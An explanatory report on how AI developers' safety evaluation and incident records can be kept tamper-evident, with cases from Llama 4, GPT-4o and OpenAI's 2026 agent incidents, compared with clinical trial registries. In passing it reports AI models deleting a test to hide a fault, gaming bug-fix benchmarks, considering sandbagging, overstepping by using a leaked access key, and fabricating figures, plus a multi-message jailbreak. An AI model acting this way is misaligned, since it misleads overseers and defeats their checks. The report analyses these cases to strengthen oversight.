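# Tamper-evident records of AI safety evaluations and anomaly reports

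## What the records are and how they can fail

Companies that train large AI models test them before release. They use the results in deciding whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, and what to tell customers and governments. A record of such tests is tamper-evident if a later reader can detect a change to it. The subject covers what a developer should have to record, how a reader years later could tell that the developer had altered the record or removed parts of it, and who should get to read it.

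The records come in three kinds. An invented developer with an invented model, M, can supply an example of each.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a scoring rule. For example, the developer tests M on 200 tasks that involve breaking into a practice computer network, and M completes 31. The developer had decided beforehand that completing 40 or more would call for extra safeguards.

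In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. M refuses to explain how to disable a car's immobiliser, but a contractor finds that it will do so if the request is split across six messages. The contractor writes down the messages and notes that they worked in four of ten tries.

An anomaly report is a written description of model behaviour that the observer did not expect, whether or not the behaviour caused harm. For example, an engineer asks M to speed up a slow program and sees that M has also deleted a test that would have exposed a fault in the new code. The engineer describes this in three sentences in the company's issue tracker.

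An auditor who knows that the evaluation had 200 tasks can ask for 200 results. For red-teaming, the auditor has at best a count of attempts to check the records against. The anomaly has no expected count, so if the engineer had not reported it, the records would show no gap.

### From transcript to system card

The rawest evaluation record is the transcript, the full record of one test run's inputs, outputs, calls to outside tools, and settings. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" more broadly to mean any record that comes from using an AI system, including timestamps, error codes and scores.

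Even records at this level can omit data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, maintains a tool called Inspect for running evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of the tool's documentation, Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes or someone interrupts it. By default, though, it keeps the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for all calls that ended in an error. The log still contains the conversation, but it lacks most of the exact data exchanged between the tool and the model, which an auditor would want in order to confirm that the model received the settings the log lists.

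Analysts then clean the logs. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as an ordinary step, and do so in their own worked example. This is sensible when the aim is to measure ability, since a crashed run gives very little evidence of it. But an auditor may want to see the removed runs, because the auditor can't tell from the cleaned logs whether a missing run crashed or somebody stopped it because it was going badly.

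More information is lost when a team reduces transcripts to scores for an internal report. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects cases that only reading the logs revealed. Some models "fixed" a software bug by finding the later, corrected version in the project's history. OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on a test of its abilities but then answered honestly, so it received the same score as if it had never considered underperforming.

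Their case study examined a customer-service benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and the logs of 13 models that had attempted it. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed: nine contradicted the policy that the models had to follow, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The main measure was the share of tasks that a model got right on all five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model in this way would make it look safer than it is.

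The last step is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to summarise its tests and safeguards. System cards tend to omit the settings used in those tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models from system cards, leaderboards and similar sources. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to re-run the test was missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings and developers 0.0%. The field for a link to a preregistration, a test plan filed with a third party before the results are known, was empty in every record. Automated pipelines collected much of this data, so some blanks may reflect details that a developer published in places the software did not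 search, but that would not easily explain the gap between developers and outsiders.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) manually reviewed 20 evaluation reports, some from developers and some from outside testers, and scored them from 0 to 2 on how fully they described the context of the tests. The average score was 0.86. The average was 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the testers were chosen and paid.

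By the time the public reads "M completed 31 of 200 tasks", the report may have lost the failed runs, the reasoning, the grader's decisions and most of the settings without anyone acting in bad faith. An auditor has to distinguish this ordinary loss of detail from deliberate manipulation.

### Five ways a record can fail

1. **Never written.** The engineer notices the deleted test and tells nobody.
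2. **Left out.** The contractor's finding sits in a company folder, and the system card describes only the attacks that M withstood. This is omission.
3. **Altered later.** M in fact completed 41 tasks, and after the release somebody changes the figure to 31.
4. **Deleted or expired.** Somebody wipes the transcripts, or the retention period (the time for which the company must keep them) runs out before anyone asks.
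5. **False when entered.** The grading program had a bug, or a tester typed in a number that no run had produced.

Some later changes are legitimate, such as correcting scores after finding a bug in a grader. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes an Inspect command that excludes samples from a finished evaluation, recalculates the results and rewrites the log file in place, keeping the earlier score along with an author and a reason. This is good bookkeeping, but it is weak evidence against a dishonest insider. The person running the command can type in any author's name, and anyone with permission to replace the file can also replace the edit history, which is stored inside it. Detecting that kind of tampering requires evidence that the insider does not control.

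### Hash, signature, timestamp and commitment

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and the same file always gives the same string. Changing "41" to "31" anywhere in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. Whoever edits a file can also compute a new hash, so a hash stored next to its file proves little until an outsider holds a copy of the hash.

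A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not when they signed it. The developer could write a new version tomorrow, put last year's date on it, and sign that.

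A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. The developer sends the file's hash to an outside authority, which adds the current time and signs both without seeing the file. The timestamp does not show when the events described in the file happened, or whether the developer had other versions.

Sometimes a developer wants to fix a fact now and reveal it later, or reveal it only to an auditor. The tool for this is a commitment, which Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define in a form that amounts to

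c = Commit(m; r)

where m is the secret message, r is a freshly drawn random value, and c is the result that the developer publishes. A commitment has to be *hiding*, so that c gives away nothing about m, and *binding*, so that the developer cannot feasibly open the same c to a different message later. One simple way to build it is to join r and m together and take the hash. To open the commitment, the developer hands over m and r, and the reader recomputes c and compares.

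The random value is needed because a hash conceals a file only if nobody can guess the file's contents. M's score on 200 tasks has 201 possible values. If the developer published the plain hash of "31 of 200", anyone could hash all 201 candidates in well under a second and find the match. With 256 random bits mixed in, they would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. Any other short or predictable entry, such as a yes-or-no answer to a known test question, needs a random value for the same reason.

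Binding only stops the developer from opening a single commitment c to two different values. A developer can still publish one commitment to "31" and another to "41" and later open whichever suits, or refuse to open either by claiming that r has been lost. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments exist and what each one is for, and a rule has to require the developer to open them.

Signatures also become less secure over time, which matters for records that may have to last ten years or more. Quantum computers may one day break the most common signature methods, so a slide presentation for the US standards agency NIST (Regenscheid, 2026) gave proposed dates for deprecating them (after 2030) and disallowing them (after 2035). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's approach to replacing them. The dates may now come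 sooner. In December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up the switch, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the agency promised a more aggressive timetable without naming the algorithms at issue.

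Anyone who can forge a 2026 signature in 2036 can fabricate a safety record that appears to date from 2026. Hash functions are less at risk, since Regenscheid's slides keep the approved symmetric methods, which cryptographers usually take to include hash functions. A developer can therefore protect an old record by getting a new timestamp on its hash, under a newer signature method, before the old method fails.

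### What tamper-evidence can and cannot catch

A tamper-evident record can still be changed, but the change leaves a mark that others can find, as with the seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. No ordinary file is tamper-proof, because whoever controls the disk can overwrite or destroy it. The methods for making records tamper-evident are older than current AI systems, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) acknowledges. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines them for an AI system that assesses grant applications. Hashes identify the exact application and output, a signature and a trusted timestamp cover the bundle, and the bundle goes into an append-only log. The log accepts new entries but no edits, and its linked hashes expose any later change or deletion.

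Such a system handles alteration best. If an outsider holds the hash of the original file, changing 41 to 31 in that file produces a mismatch. Deletion is also detectable, because the hash no longer has a matching file. But the hash cannot restore the file or show whether somebody destroyed the transcripts or the retention period ran out. Only a retention rule and a second copy help with those problems.

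Omission is harder to detect. If the developer submits a hash for every run as it happens, an auditor can compare the full list with the system card and ask about any runs the card leaves out. But a developer who chooses which runs to submit can produce a list that is intact and still selective. Tamper-evidence helps against omission only when something else determines what the list should contain, such as a test plan filed in advance or software that logs every run automatically.

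Tamper evidence does not help with the other two failures. There is no hash for an event that nobody wrote down, and a valid timestamp does not make a false entry true. A record can also give a false picture without anyone lying. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a test supports a claim of safety only if the evaluators thought of all the relevant threats, chose tasks that fairly represent the dangerous ones, and drew out the model's full ability. They argue that developers often cannot justify these assumptions at present. Luck and colleagues note that a developer who knows the audit questions in advance can build a model that passes a cryptographically sound audit but does badly on new questions of the same sort. A reader of that audit would draw the wrong conclusion even though every number in it is correct.

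### Who reads the record

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "authorised parties" to be able to reconstruct and verify what an AI agent did. Who counts as authorised is a separate decision, and the candidates need different things. A company's board needs the unresolved findings before it decides whether to approve a release. An auditor needs the transcripts and the freedom to choose which ones to open. A regulator has to compare what the company did with what the law or the company's own policy required. A court may examine the records years later and will need to know who wrote an entry, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. The information the public gets comes mostly from the system card.

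Publishing everything would serve all of them, but developers have reasons not to. Test questions that become public can end up in the next model's training data, and transcripts can contain trade secrets, personal information or working instructions for causing harm. Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a low-tech option in which auditors work inside the company, on company devices or in closed rooms, under a duty of confidentiality. With commitments, the developer can publish c and give m and r to the auditor. Anyone can later check that the file an auditor vouched for, or one presented to a judge, is the file the developer committed to before the release.

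## Two 2025 releases: Llama 4 and GPT-4o

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Meta had tested many versions privately, but the public saw only one score. OpenAI released its update despite misgivings from its own testers and withdrew it within days.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. A model with skill θᵢ beats a model with skill θⱼ with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). The published score is the logarithm of a model's skill, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a lead of 50 points means winning about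 57% of the votes.

Developers can also enter unreleased models in LMArena under code names. LMArena collects votes, tells the developer the score and takes the model down. Its leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, so a developer can enter ten versions and release the one that scored highest without the public seeing the other nine scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count these hidden entries. Between January and March 2025 they collected about 5,800 votes from the site and asked the unnamed models who had built them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They attributed ten to Google. Models' answers about who built them are weak evidence, since some of LMArena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. Several of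 the researchers also disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But LMArena confirmed to 404 Media that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release (*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*), so only the exact count is in doubt.

When Llama 4 came out, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it second on the LMArena leaderboard. Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the score belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version Meta had released (Digital Watch, *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*). In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, and promised to add the public version of Maverick. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel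 told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" (*Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

A rumour of outright cheating on benchmarks also spread online. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called it "simply not true", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. When Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account fits what Meta's documentation had already revealed about Maverick, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because he had also said he had almost no part in the language models after the original Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

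### What reporting the best of n does

Suppose a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and luck in the voting moves each measured score up or down by 10 points with equal chance. A single copy averages 1,200. With two copies, the better score is 1,210 unless both are unlucky, which happens one time in four, so the best score averages 1,205. With five copies, all are unlucky only one time in 32, and the best score averages about 1,209. The developer can thus report a higher score without improving the model or falsifying any result, by leaving out the lower scores. Publication bias in medicine works the same way.

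On the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues calculate that chance error has a standard deviation of 6.34 points once a model has 3,000 votes. They estimate the gain from picking the best of *n* identical models as

gain ≈ 6.34 × √(2 ln n)

which comes to 17.7 points for 50 models. The formula runs somewhat high. The largest of 50 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the middle, which would be 14.3 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points.

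That is enough to move a model a few places. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer benefits from that noise by entering twice and keeping the higher score.

The disagreement over larger gains concerns variants that really differ. LMArena objected to an early simulation that showed a gain of about 100 points, because the result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The revised paper simulates the votes themselves and reports about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 points for 10.

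About 47 of those 50 points would reflect real differences in how much voters like each variant. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If chance error has a standard deviation of 6.34 points, it accounts for about 6% of the variance (6.34² / 27²), and so for about 3 of the 50 points. This supports LMArena's argument in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The argument works only if the developer then releases the winning model, but Meta advertised the score of one version of Maverick and released another.

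Luck can matter much more in a safety test, where the developer wants a low score. The invented model M has a threshold for extra safeguards of 40 tasks out of 200. If M completes 43 on average, with the same independent chance of success on each task, a single run will score below 40 a little more than a quarter of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, that score will be below 40 about 80% of the time. A reader who sees "37 of 200" cannot tell whether it is the result of a single run or the lowest of five without knowing how many runs there were.

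The Llama 4 case is an example of omission, one of the five ways a record can fail. Nobody has shown that Meta altered or deleted a score, and 1417 was a real result for the model Meta entered. A dated record would have worked unusually well here, because LMArena ran every test and so had a list that Meta could not remove entries from. If LMArena had published the date, developer and final score of each private entry when Llama 4 came out, readers would have seen that Meta had tried about 27 versions. If Meta had also published a hash of the model it entered, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the file it released. Neither step would have shown whether voters' preference for chatty answers measures anything useful.

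Singh and colleagues asked for something close to this. They wanted every score published permanently and private entries capped, for example at three at a time. LMArena has moved partly in this direction. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that voters first tried anonymously keeps a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes after its release to offset any luck in the earlier ones. A developer who offers a model on the site before its general release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. But developers may still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a variant partway through, so readers still do not know *n*.

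### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the main source for what happened inside the company.

OpenAI had run offline evaluations of the update, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do. Expert staff also talked to the model, a step they called "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions.

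The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call this sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to release the update.

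The favorable results were weaker evidence than they appeared. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It now believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied on these ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their usage patterns. OpenAI therefore based its release decision partly on the same kind of user approval that it had partly trained the model to win. Of the evidence it considered, only the testers' impressions both lacked this weakness and counted against release.

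By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations that week. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It does not mention that testers had raised doubts or that OpenAI had weighed them before the release, but the longer post of 2 May includes both facts. Willison, who had criticised the shorter post as "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The public knows about the testers' doubts because OpenAI chose to describe them.

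Two of the five failures apply. Nobody had recorded a measurement of sycophancy, because nobody had made one. The public account was also incomplete. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update and that its release notes had too little information about the changes. It is unclear whether the testers put their doubts in writing at the time.

If the testers wrote down their concerns, a dated copy would show what they said and who read it before approving the release. OpenAI summed up their views as "slightly off" after the update had failed, and the original notes might be blunter or vaguer. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and notes from all of them would show whether testers had similar doubts every time. If they did, overruling them in April was an easier mistake to make than if they had never objected before.

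A better record would probably not have stopped the release. The decision-makers already knew about the misgivings and gave them less weight than the user data. OpenAI's most relevant change was a promise to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. None of these promises requires OpenAI to keep the testers' notes or show them to an outsider.

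### Undisclosed incidents in 2026

A case from 2026 is well documented, mostly thanks to outsiders. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents first posted successfully on 24 May. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the posting stopped a day later.

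OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from human values and safety goals, as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a less favourable account from Reuters, which reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the matter for weeks and hidden it while they dealt with a separate security breach. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

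A moderator had deleted many of the agents' posts, but the researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki software's edit history, which OpenAI did not control. If the agents had written only to OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had no record to work from.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model found a leaked access key on the internet, used it to look for earnings figures, and made the figures up when it still could not get them. All six involved unreleased models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

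OpenAI also adopted reporting rules, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then sort it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

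This is an improvement on 2025. A tester or engineer at OpenAI who notices something odd now has somewhere to report it and a target date for publication. But OpenAI still decides which cases count and how quickly to handle each one. When it announced the rules, it wrote that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". Outsiders would need to know how many cases OpenAI's employees flagged, and when, to check whether the company had left any out.

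## Clinical trial registries

A clinical trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a trial before its results are known. The best-known registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, is run by the US National Library of Medicine and listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Journals and governments began to require registration because published trials tended to be the ones that had gone well. Doctors could not tell from journals how many trials had gone badly, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena could not tell how many versions of Llama 4 Meta had tried.

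### What the journals left out

Measuring the gap requires a list of trials that does not depend on publication. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had. A company must register with FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results of the planned analysis, with raw data that FDA's statisticians use to check them.

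The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial. They matched articles to trials by details such as drug, dose, number of patients and lead investigator, and asked the manufacturer when searches found nothing. They then compared each article's main result with the FDA's verdict on the same trial.

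| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable trials were neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug missed the trial's main goal but did well on several lesser ones. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. FDA's files listed 74 trials, 38 of them (51%) positive. The journals also overstated how well the drugs worked. On average, the drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations of patients' scores in the articles, but by only 0.31 in FDA's data.

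Twenty-two of the unfavourable trials were not published. Another 11 were published as positive through outcome switching, a subtler practice in which researchers emphasise a result other than the one they had planned to judge the trial by. Nine of those articles left out the planned main result, and two placed it after more favourable results.

Switching outcomes can make an ineffective drug look effective because a trial measures many things. Suppose researchers test 12 unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing. At the usual 5% error rate, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of favouring the drug by luck and the same chance of favouring the placebo. The chance that at least one favours the drug is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. Researchers who pick their outcome after seeing the data can therefore announce a success about ten times as often as researchers who named one outcome beforehand.

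Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them. They could count the unpublished trials only because companies had to give the FDA a full list of a drug's trials before they could sell it.

### What a sponsor has to file

Suppose a company plans to give 200 patients a new antidepressant and another 200 a placebo. As the trial's sponsor, it files a registry entry before the first patient joins. The entry lists the treatments, the number of patients, who may take part, and the primary outcome, which is the result by which the company will judge the trial. A useful entry gives the measurement and the time, such as "change in score on the Hamilton depression scale after eight weeks". If the company wrote only "improvement in mood", it could choose a scale and a date later.

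The registry publishes the entry with a date. The company can edit it afterwards, and often has good reason to, but the registry keeps every earlier version public. If the company changes a period in the entry from eight weeks to six after seeing the data, a reader can find both versions and the date of the change. This makes the entry tamper-evident without cryptography, because the registry, not the company, holds the old versions.

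The company normally has a year after the last patient's eight-week assessment to submit results. These go into tables with fixed fields in the same entry, whether or not a journal accepts an article. If the company submits nothing, the public can see that the entry is past its deadline and has no results.

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, as Kaplan and Irvin (2015) note in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required registration before the first patient enrols for publication in its member journals, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* reports. This gave researchers a strong motive to register, but it had little effect on companies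 that did not want to publish.

Congress went further with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors to report results as well as register trials. A rule under the act, in effect since 18 January 2017, requires them to upload the full trial protocol and statistical plan with their results. The law is weaker than the editors' policy in that it allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. It also doesn't cover most of the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, including observational studies and phase 1 drug trials, the small early trials that mainly test safety. A federal court ruling in February 2020 extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

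### Results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had registered none of the 30 trials published before 2000, but had registered, before publication, all 25 published from 2000 onwards. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the later ones (8%).

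Because all the unregistered trials came before 2000 and all the registered ones after, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. Ordinary heart treatment improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, such as a change in the use of placebo comparisons, which were about as common before 2000 (60%) as after (64%). They say that their study does not show causation.

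ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and the start dates in Kaplan and Irvin's table put 18 of the 25 later trials before that year. Researchers therefore registered those trials before publishing them but after starting them. Late registration could still discourage researchers from switching outcomes when they wrote up their results, but it could not commit them to an outcome before any data came in.

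Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose a headline result afterwards, almost half could have reported success, close to the 57% that did in the earlier period. This doesn't show that the earlier researchers switched outcomes, but seven of the 30 earlier articles had not specified a primary outcome at all.

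Antidepressant trials provide a second before-and-after comparison. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares four drugs that FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 with older antidepressants. Journals reported seven of the newer drugs' 15 negative trials in line with FDA's verdict, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. New registration and reporting rules introduced between the two periods may have contributed, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

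Vilazodone, one of the four drugs, shows how much a record's completeness depends on who keeps it. FDA's files contained all seven of its trials. The two positive trials appeared in journals, while the five negative ones went unpublished. The paper gives ClinicalTrials.gov numbers only for the positive trials.

### Checking articles against the registry

Registering a trial's outcomes deters researchers from switching them only if somebody compares the registered outcomes with the published article. The COMPare project at Oxford did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team compared each article with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if it found none, with the last version of the registry entry from before the start (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). It accepted any change that the article declared.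 Checking one trial took between one and seven hours.

COMPare found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 unplanned outcomes, more than five per trial, and did not label them as new. COMPare did not judge whether the changes altered a trial's conclusion, so the 87% does not measure how many articles were misleading. A systematic review that the team cites found a narrower problem, a discrepancy in a primary outcome, in a median of 31% of trials across 27 studies.

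The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, while *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. *JAMA*'s editors suggested that errors in registry entries were more the responsibility of the people overseeing the registries. Editors at *The New England Journal of Medicine* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the documents, though this can take up to seven hours.

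The editors of a third journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, complained, with some justification, that registry entries are often vague, outdated or wrong. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. Old versions of an entry help readers only if the first version was precise and the sponsor kept its filings consistent.

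Ramagopalan and colleagues (2014) examined version histories on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that sponsors had changed the primary outcome in 28,229 of 89,204 registered trials, or 32%. That count includes every kind of change, so an unknown share are clarifications and corrections. Readers have to look at what changed and when, because a change made after the data are collected deserves far more suspicion than one made before the first patient enrolls.

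Some distortion leaves no trace in a registry. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* tracked 105 antidepressant trials from the FDA's files to publication. Journals published 25 of the 52 trials that the FDA had judged negative or questionable. Ten of those 25 articles omitted or switched outcomes, which made the results appear positive. Another five kept the planned outcomes, but their abstracts concluded that the drug worked.

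### Late and missing results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured how often sponsors complied with the law on reporting results once the 2017 rule was in force. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the 4,209 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov with results due, and for 64% by the end of the paper's study period. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

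The newest official figure is not much better. In April 2026, FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. FDA did not say which years its analysis covered, and it may have selected trials differently from DeVito and colleagues, so the two figures do not establish a trend. FDA sent reminders on 30 March to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

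Researchers also fail to register many trials in advance. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. Results appeared in the registry for 46% of the trials and in journal articles for 69%.

The FDA has strong enforcement powers but seldom uses them. It first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to fix the problem, and may then issue a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor still hasn't acted after 30 days, the FDA can fine it for each further day. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* gives the maximum fine as $10,000 a day, while Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* gives the 2026 figure as $15,107.

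By 24 April 2026, FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows no fine against any of the eight. The advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to do more. FDA agreed to make its pre-notices public but refused to commit to fines (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

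The law has nevertheless made it possible for outsiders to work out which trials have overdue results without FDA's help, because the registry's data are public. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* does this for individual trials and sponsors, and adds up the fines that the government could have imposed. Nobody could have compiled such a list when the only evidence of a trial was an article about it.

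### The records beneath the registry

The sponsor supplies everything in a registry entry, but other US regulations govern the underlying data. One of them, 21 CFR Part 11 (separate from the registry rule, 42 CFR Part 11), applies to electronic records that companies keep to meet FDA's requirements. It requires systems that automatically log who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. Changes must not hide what was recorded earlier. The company must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record itself and let FDA inspect and copy it.

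If a nurse enters a depression score of 21 and a coordinator later changes it to 12, the system's audit trail keeps both scores, with the name and time for each. This is stronger than the edit history in UK AISI's Inspect tool, which relies on self-declared names. But the company or its contractor runs the system, and an administrator with enough access might be able to rewrite the audit trail too.

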